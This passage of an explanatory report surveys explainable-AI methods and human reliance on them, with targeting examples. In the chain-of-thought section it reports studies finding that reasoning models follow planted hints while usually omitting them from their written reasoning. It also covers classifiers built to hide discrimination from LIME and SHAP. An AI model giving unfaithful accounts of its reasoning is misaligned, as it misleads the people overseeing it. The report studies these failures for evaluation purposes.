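Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used method SHAP on this rule. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights can violate the first property, as in the example above, where LIME's model gives 0.90 for the original photograph instead of 0.93. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values. The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features, more than a million for 20 patches, so software estimates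 the values from a sample of these combinations.

The proof can make SHAP sound more certain than it is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it leaves open the choice of v, which decides what the classifier receives when a feature is "absent". A network needs a number for every pixel, so the software has to put something in the gap. Lundberg and Lee's method uses, in effect, an average over what the training data suggest. But the launchers' training photographs are nearly all of deserts, so filling the gap from them may simply put the sand back:

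| Visible in the photograph | Score with grey in the gaps | Score with training pictures in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Rail only | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Background only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the scores in the last column, the rail's value rises to 0.325 and the background's falls to 0.025. The classifier and photograph are the same, and both calculations follow the formula exactly, but an analyst who saw only the second result would conclude that the desert hardly mattered.

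### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers at first judged saliency maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more objective test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights erases what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

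As researchers randomised more of the model's layers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same picture throughout. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird survived the randomisation of several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, soon bore no relation to the originals. An analyst who looked only at the map's brightness could have missed the change in signs.

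In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training set but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the label. Such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. Outlines often coincide with the parts of an object that people consider important, which helps explain why the maps had seemed convincing.

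Later work weakened the randomisation test without overturning its main finding. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, because guided backpropagation passed a modified version in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues (2023) found that some similarity scores stay misleadingly high because structure from the input survives the randomisation. Engineers still use the test and still find methods that fail it. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease that ran the test on only 40 images, SmoothGrad maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM.

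A method can pass the test and still mark the wrong thing, since its map may change with the weights without showing what the network relied on. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer helped to predict the label.

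The maps marked the watermark only slightly more strongly for those networks than for the others, although the difference should have been large if the maps showed what a network had learned. Across five popular methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps marked the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks.

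Highlighting the watermark may have been correct for the networks that had never seen one. Their accuracy fell slightly on watermarked pictures, so the mark probably did affect their scores, and a faithful map should show that. This defence is weaker for the networks that had seen watermarks equally often on cats and dogs, because their accuracy was almost the same with and without the mark. They may still have used the mark to cancel out its own effect on the picture. The experiment covered one kind of mark and did not include LIME or Grad-CAM. For the five methods it did cover, it suggests a simple reason for the mistake about the truck. A rail is bright with straight edges and sand is smooth, so the map may highlight the rail whichever one the classifier used.

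### Unreliable scores for saliency maps

If people cannot judge maps by eye, engineers need a numerical measure of faithfulness. They usually use deletion, blanking out the map's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and recording how quickly the label's score falls. A faster fall suggests a more faithful map. They can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the score should fall slowly if the map is faithful.

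Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested these scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, with funding from the research alliance's two sponsors. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small colour pictures, using a network that classified 86% of such pictures correctly. They then used statistics from psychological testing to measure agreement between pictures, treating each picture as an examiner who ranks the five methods. Agreement of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest agreement for any score was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its map for a new picture.

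The two orders of deletion also gave conflicting results. Methods that did best when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels first did worst when they deleted the lowest-ranked first. In the second case, an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was among the best. This is partly because painting over the pixels along an edge in one colour does not remove the edge. If engineers paint the launch rail grey, for example, they leave a grey strip in the same shape. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one set of pictures, and present the result as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable.

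In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on a larger network and found the same weakness. The ranking changed depending on whether black, noise, a blur or something else replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens even with a linear model, so the complexity of neural networks is not the cause. For a linear model, integrated gradients is among the best methods if zeros replace the pixels, but simple gradient maps are the best if noise does. None of the common replacements both removed the information and left an image similar to those the network was trained on. They designed a replacement that balances these two aims better, but engineers have to generate it separately for each model.

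The engineers' test of the truck has this flaw too. The classifier's training data may not have included any trucks on plain grey, so the unfamiliar image could partly explain the fall to 0.20. A photograph of the same truck parked on grass would be better evidence.

Work from 2026 has made the tests stricter without settling which methods to trust. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, found that the same maps beat a random ordering of pixels when the researchers added the marked pixels to a blank image, but lost to it when they deleted those pixels from the original. The diseased texture covered most of the leaf, so plenty of evidence remained after any one region was deleted. Images of desert would cause the same difficulty, because a single texture fills most of the frame.

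Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) set a minimum standard in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They had built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online reviews and wanted a map that could justify a rejection on appeal. They accept a map only if deleting the region it highlights lowers the detector's score clearly more than deleting the region chosen by the best of three maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and an outline of the edges. Their reported counts use an easier comparison, against random noise alone. Of 17 maps, 12 clearly beat random noise on locally edited photographs and eight did so on fully generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either kind, although Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test in 2018. On an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat random noise.

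The performance of a saliency method depends on the model it explains, so a supplier cannot rely on results published for someone else's network. Kuturin and colleagues add that meeting their standard does not prove that a method is faithful, since the method only has to beat a map that contains no information about the detector. They did not test whether the saliency maps helped moderators decide.

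### Fragile and manipulated explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that someone can change an explanation without changing the label. They took 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly and altered them in ways that people could not see. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed, but the saliency maps shifted, often to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant. In one example, the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck. Even after random changes of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000.

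Explanations by example were also fragile. For a photograph of a sunflower, the method first identified pictures of sunflowers and yellow petals as the most influential training images. After the alteration, it identified pink and red roses instead, although the network's confidence in the sunflower label had increased. The alliance's research had found that users preferred explanation by example, so this fragility also matters to the truck's analyst.

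Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume a model treats similar inputs similarly only if it reasons about them in a similar way. On that assumption, two very different maps for two nearly identical photographs cannot both be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that both gradient maps can be correct, because each measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and that sensitivity changes sharply from one input to the next. Their argument is sound for gradients, but it doesn't make the maps much more useful to the analyst. If invisible noise can move the bright patch from the rail to a cloud, she can learn almost nothing from the patch about the next photograph, or about the same truck a second later.

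A model's owner can also deceive people about how it makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants a regulator to approve a discriminatory model. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, using records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. They showed that such classifiers could keep discriminating while LIME and SHAP identified harmless features as the important ones. They report that the explanations did not identify race or gender as important for any test case.

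A regulator could have caught these classifiers more simply by comparing their decisions about real people by race or gender. Each classifier gave everyone in one group the same answer and everyone else the opposite one, so the pattern would have been obvious. An examiner who can only query a supplier's model and read explanations of its answers is in a much weaker position than one who also has records of its decisions.

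Mathematical results support checking specific questions directly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though the theorem does not show that they always fail. They found that once the question is defined, running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it can work better than many of the complex methods. For the truck, that would mean running the model on photographs of launchers and fuel trucks on sand, grass and snow.

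*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that when features occur together, as rails and deserts did in the training photographs, no ranking of their importance can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves them unordered. Engineers could train two equally accurate classifiers, one relying more on rails and the other more on sand. A faithful ranking must put rails first for one and sand first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A true explanation of one particular classifier is still possible, which is what a tribunal needs after a strike. But that explanation may become false when the supplier retrains the model, even if the accuracy stays the same.

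### Language models that explain themselves

In the chain of models described earlier, a language model translates an intercepted message and could also generate a written explanation of why it labels the message a threat. Many current models generate a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer. It looks much more like an explanation than a saliency map does, and it can describe causes that a highlighted patch could not show. But it is also output from the same network, so it needs testing too.

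Researchers often use planted hints to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that favours one option, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often followed such hints but cited other grounds in their reasoning.

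In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

Newer measurements are higher but vary widely. The same paper reports that Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. These results don't establish that models improved between 2025 and 2026, because the researchers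 tested different models and may have counted a "mention" differently. A buyer can learn little about one model's faithfulness from another model's figure.

The hint test also detects only one kind of failure. A chain of thought can omit a cause and still describe some of the real reasoning, or mention the hint and misdescribe everything else. Other tests therefore alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the main ones:

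- Ask for an answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the text, it should change.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the words did not produce it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns these ideas into three conditions. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer. It must be complete, so that everything in the prompt that affects the answer appears in the reasoning. And it must be necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. A hint that affects the answer but isn't mentioned in the reasoning violates completeness. Reasoning that the model produces after it has in effect chosen an answer violates necessity, even if every sentence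 in it is correct.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often continue to generate reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another 2026 experiment, in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that the steps stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the text. An analyst who skips to the final paragraph, where the model sets out its conclusion neatly, may be reading the part that affected the answer least.

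The evidence that written reasoning is faithful is stronger for difficult problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes the finding of Emmons and colleagues (2025) that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. For example, a model that cannot do a long calculation in one step has to write down intermediate results and use them. Planning fuel for a convoy may be a task of this kind. Rating a phone's owner seven out of ten for membership of an enemy force probably is not, since a model can produce a single number without any written steps. The written reasons for such a rating deserve the least trust, even though an analyst may want to read them most.

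Researchers have not agreed on how to combine these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that each test relies on different assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the task and the model. It calls measuring faithfulness "an open validation problem", a description that also fits saliency maps.

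### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of what it writes, commonly with probes or sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept, such as "the user favours option C", from the numbers in one of the model's layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

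With these tools, researchers can do the kind of test that Charles River Analytics did on its pedestrian detector. They can turn a feature up or down while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. If suppressing the feature for the user's opinion changes the answer back from C, the opinion affected the answer, regardless of what the chain of thought contains.

Finding the right feature is harder, because a sparse autoencoder may produce thousands of them and testing each one takes time. Researchers would like a quick way to predict which ones matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features with the effects of changing those features. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.256, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. SHAP scores could not predict whether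 a feature would push the output up or down. The weights of a linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. These scores might help researchers decide which features to test first, but they are too weak to replace testing the features directly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions and does not push a model to base them on variables that people can read. Probes and sparse autoencoders may find such variables, but they are not guaranteed to. A probe can detect a concept that the model represents but does not use. The paper instead proposes building readable variables into the model from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that such designs need the same tests as any other explanation. Researchers once assumed that attention, which sets how much each word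 in a language model draws on the others, was readable in this way, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

For now, internal methods are best at checking a suspicion someone already has. Engineers who suspect that the truck classifier relies on sand can train a probe for sand, suppress what it finds, and see whether the launcher score changes. If none of them thinks of sand, they may find the rail, confirm that it has some effect, and stop there.

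## Whether explanations help operators rely on a system correctly

An explanation can describe the classifier accurately and still lead the analyst to make worse decisions than before. Her commander needs her to trust the system appropriately, but explanations can lead her to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

In a hypothetical case, software recommends treating 100 vehicles as missile launchers, and 80 of them are launchers. The analyst accepts or rejects each recommendation. She does this once without explanations and once, on a similar set of 100, with them:

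| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All recommendations accepted | 78 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations made the operator more willing to accept recommendations but much worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepted 87.5% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 47.5 percentage points. With them, she accepted 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. She accepted 14 more recommendations with explanations but made 80 correct decisions, two fewer than without them and the same number she would have made by accepting every recommendation unread.

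The totals also count all mistakes equally. With explanations, she missed six fewer launchers but mistook eight more harmless vehicles for launchers, which a commander planning a strike may consider a much worse result overall.

The same episode could look like a success on a questionnaire, because the analyst's trust, satisfaction and understanding could all rise while her decisions got worse. DARPA measured reliance separately from satisfaction and understanding, and one framework that Zhang and colleagues cite also lists trust and appropriate trust as separate criteria.

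*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts operators' decisions in much the same way. It classes accepting right advice and correctly overriding wrong advice as calibrated trust, overriding right advice as distrust, and accepting wrong advice as overtrust. In a fifth outcome, the operator overrides wrong advice but makes a different mistake, as when a system labels a cargo truck a missile launcher and the analyst rejects the label but calls it a fuel truck. An explanation that only casts doubt on a label would not prevent this. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise as systems reveal more, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

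### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst follows wrong advice, for instance by accepting the label "missile launcher" for a fuel truck. In an error of omission, she overlooks a launcher because the software did not draw a box around it. Explanations of the software's alerts cannot help her with errors of omission, since there is no alert to explain.

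The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have military precedents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures of a Patriot missile system's automated identification and a habit of deferring to its automatic settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of aversion. It reports that the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

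To study both tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. Each person had seven or ten seconds per picture and gave an answer. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

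People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people trust AI once they know a little about it and see its limits as they learn more. These rates are weaker evidence about whether people trust AI appropriately, because they include every change of answer, even those from wrong to right.

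Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring appropriate trust when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and civilians in 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

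Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and answered three years before the cadets, when most of them could not yet have used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

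The figures for algorithm aversion call for more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted advice as followed only when a participant changed their answer. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). That total therefore probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds would be counted as rejecting the advice, even though they agreed with it.

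None of these participants saw an explanation, but a single sentence about testing affected the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, whereas the young civilians made almost no distinction. Paying attention to a test record is sensible if the record is true. In this experiment the "well tested" source was no more likely to be right, so an unsupported claim from a supplier would presumably have had the same effect.

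Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### The US Army's model of what to show an operator

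Chen and colleagues based their proposal on situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing environment, at three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An analyst might perceive a truck and two people beside it, comprehend that the people are preparing to fire a missile, and project that they will be ready in five minutes.

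The Army's model applies the same levels to the software that advises her. Suppose a planning program recommends sending a drone to look at the truck again. The display could show:

- Level 1, the system's state, goal and plan: "Send drone 2 by the northern route."
- Level 2, its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "Drone 2 has an infrared camera, and there is fog to the south."
- Level 3, its projection and the uncertainty in it: "Arrival in six minutes. 70% chance that the truck is still there. The weather report is two hours old."

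Chen and colleagues call this "agent transparency", but they mean a quality of the display, and most of what the display shows would count as explanation in the sense used here. An operator could have all three levels without access to the model's weights. In Endsley's model each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its projected outcome.

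Level 3 is the main addition to the explanations described so far. A saliency map or a statement such as "it has a launch rail" shows what led to the output, but a commander also wants to know what will happen if she acts on it.

### Experiments with drones, robots and convoys

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model by having people direct several unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons, projections and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Someone who always followed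 the software would therefore have been right in 15 of 24 missions.

Performance improved each time more detail was shown, while workload and response time did not rise. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, adds that the participants were students and that they were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw the most information. This is direct evidence that explanations can help people trust a system appropriately.

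Participants also reported more trust in the software when it showed them more information, although it was wrong equally often at every level. That looks like the kind of unearned trust that Chen and colleagues had warned against. The review suggests, however, that software that reveals its uncertainty may earn trust in its ability to recognise its limits. The behaviour of Mercado and colleagues' participants supports this view, but the trust ratings alone could not have shown whether the software had earned their trust or only persuaded them.

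Adding projections and uncertainty information together made it unclear which had helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a replication with a slightly different display. People again performed best when they saw everything, including the uncertainty, but this time they took longer to respond. Selkowitz and colleagues studied people working with a simulated robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Projections helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict its future state, but adding information about uncertainty didn't help further.

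Of these studies, the one by Helldin and colleagues is closest to the truck case. People identified targets with the help of an automated classifier, and information about the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors improved their classifications but slowed them down and increased their workload. Users may also dislike such information. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a display for managing unmanned vehicles. When the display showed uncertainty, operators performed better, but usability appeared to fall. A manufacturer who chose the display that users rated highest might therefore have removed information that helped them.

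Adding detail to an explanation can also undo its benefit. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the age of the report, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The short reason reduced complacency and improved people's choices. Adding the age of the report brought complacency back to about the level of the group that saw no reasons.

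The age of a report matters because fog may clear in an hour, but people had to work out for themselves what the age implied. The two groups that made worse decisions also reported more trust than the group that did best, so choosing the display with the highest reported trust would have meant choosing a worse one. In a second experiment, where people also had information about the alternative route, reasons seemed to harm the performance of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

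All these results come from simulations, and the review mostly assesses a model its own authors developed. The results support showing operators reasons and likely outcomes in a form they can use at once, but not adding detail for its own sake.

### When a confidence score is enough

A single calibrated number could convey much of the information about uncertainty in these displays. Calibrated means that of 100 outputs scored 0.8, about 80 should be right. A commander can use a calibrated score to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting, which no saliency map makes possible.

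Let p be the chance that the truck is a launcher, W the cost of striking it if it is not, and M the cost of sparing it if it is. The expected cost of striking is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Striking has the lower expected cost only if

p > W / (W + M).

If the commander considers a mistaken strike 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for striking is 19/20 = 0.95, so she should wait if the calibrated score is 0.93. The explanation "it has a launch rail" would not help her with this calculation and might lead her to skip it.

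Scores can be calibrated without helping the analyst decide which recommendations to reject. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and the software scores every one at 0.8, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the 20 wrong ones. Suppose instead that it scores 80 of them at 0.9, of which 72 are right, and 20 at 0.4, of which eight are right. These scores are also calibrated, but if she accepts the first group and rejects the second, she accepts 72 right recommendations and rejects 12 wrong ones. That makes 84 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table above.

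Such a score is more useful to an analyst than an explanation when she has no information about the case that the software lacks. If she has only the same photograph and can get less from it than the classifier can, she has nothing to check the classifier's reasons against. An explanation becomes valuable when she has information of her own. In Mercado and colleagues' missions, the software made mistakes because its data lacked relevant facts, so a score calculated from those data could not have revealed the mistakes. An operator who can see that a plan avoids a road because of a minefield, and who knows that engineers cleared the mines yesterday, can correct the plan.

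Scores and explanations also fail in different circumstances. A score that was calibrated in testing can be badly wrong under new conditions, as in the Air Force trial with the unfamiliar sensor angle. An explanation might expose such a failure, but only if it is faithful and someone recognises the problem. Operators of a targeting system therefore need both a calibrated score and a warning when an input is unfamiliar.

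### The average over many experiments

Results from laboratory experiments outside the military are less favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

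Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about the measured results would have done better to use the stronger one alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them.

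What mattered was who was better at the task. When people were better alone, adding AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
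| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the value of an analyst's review depends on how accurate her classifier is. In the Pentagon data published in 2024, human analysts recognised objects much more accurately than Maven did, so an analyst working with that software might well be more accurate than either alone. With a classifier that was right 95% of the time, many of her overrides would be mistakes, and the explanations that once helped her find errors could give her reasons to reject correct labels.

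Explanations had no effect on average, but results varied enormously between experiments. Explanations could help in some settings and do harm in others, and these effects would partly cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues expected some factors to work only in combination, but they had too few studies to test this.

### Explanations without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found signs of such a pattern. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the review included such feedback.

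When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its plausible range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made little difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how far to trust them.

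That is plausible, since an analyst can only discover that "it has a launch rail" often accompanies wrong labels if someone tells her which labels were wrong. But the evidence comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied feedback alone. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect directly.

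Berger and colleagues write that delayed or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. If they are right, targeting is a difficult place to use explanations, because an analyst may never find out what a destroyed truck was carrying. Armed forces could instead give her feedback in training, using recorded images of vehicles that people have identified on the ground. The training would have to include the classifier's typical mistakes, because an analyst who practises only on its successes will learn to agree with it.

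### Reading a robot's rules

In its recent programmes, DARPA has placed its hopes in systems that reason in logic, assuming that people can check the reasoning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a version of that assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. Researchers often describe such rules as interpretable because they have exact meanings.

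Siu and colleagues gave 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. This is difficult because they have to consider all the plans the rules allow. An invented example is the rule "reach the flag at some point, and be at home at some point". A plan that fetches the flag and carries it home obeys this rule, but so does a plan that starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there. Someone who stops after finding the winning plan will approve a faulty rule.

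The participants were right 45% of the time, when guessing among the three answers would give 33%. They tended to approve rules whether or not the rules were sound, so they did particularly badly on rules that allowed a loss. Approving such a rule is the mistake that matters most in a real system. Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Participants who knew formal methods, the field that uses such logic, scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

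Only 13 participants were in that experienced group, and none had trained for this task. The experiment also tested whether people could check the rules by hand. A computer can sometimes do this for them, if someone has correctly written down what counts as winning. In a strike, people still have to judge whether the formal rules match the commander's intent, and this experiment suggests that they tend to conclude that the rules do match.

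### Lay people, artificial tasks and weak explanations

Researchers who favour explanations can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from people and tasks unlike those in high-stakes use. Vaccaro and colleagues collected studies of doctors, students and online workers, and concede that the tasks may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had seconds to identify unfamiliar aircraft, without the radar tracks and colleagues that a military operator would have. The West Point cadets had military training but were not yet officers, and they faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

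Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and others that some studies gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the AI's mistakes from its successes, accepting a mistake does not show that participants are biased.

The explanations tested were often poor ones. Many common saliency maps fail basic tests of whether they describe the model. Finding no benefit from an unfaithful explanation is good evidence against the explanations that suppliers could sell at the time, but little evidence that a faithful one would also fail to help.

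These objections would be more convincing if developers had produced better studies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned anything like a user test in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had tested their explanations on people.

The true share is probably higher, since the search would have missed any paper that described a user study only in its main text. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had involved users, and argue that even if they had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would include tests. On either figure, most developers have not checked whether their explanations help users.

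The 128 studies also had weaknesses. Thirteen did not report their number of participants. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Such studies could not reveal the pattern in the invented example, where acceptance rose and accuracy fell. To detect it, an experiment must include cases where the system is wrong and separately count how often people accept its advice in those cases.

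### Showing the evidence for several answers

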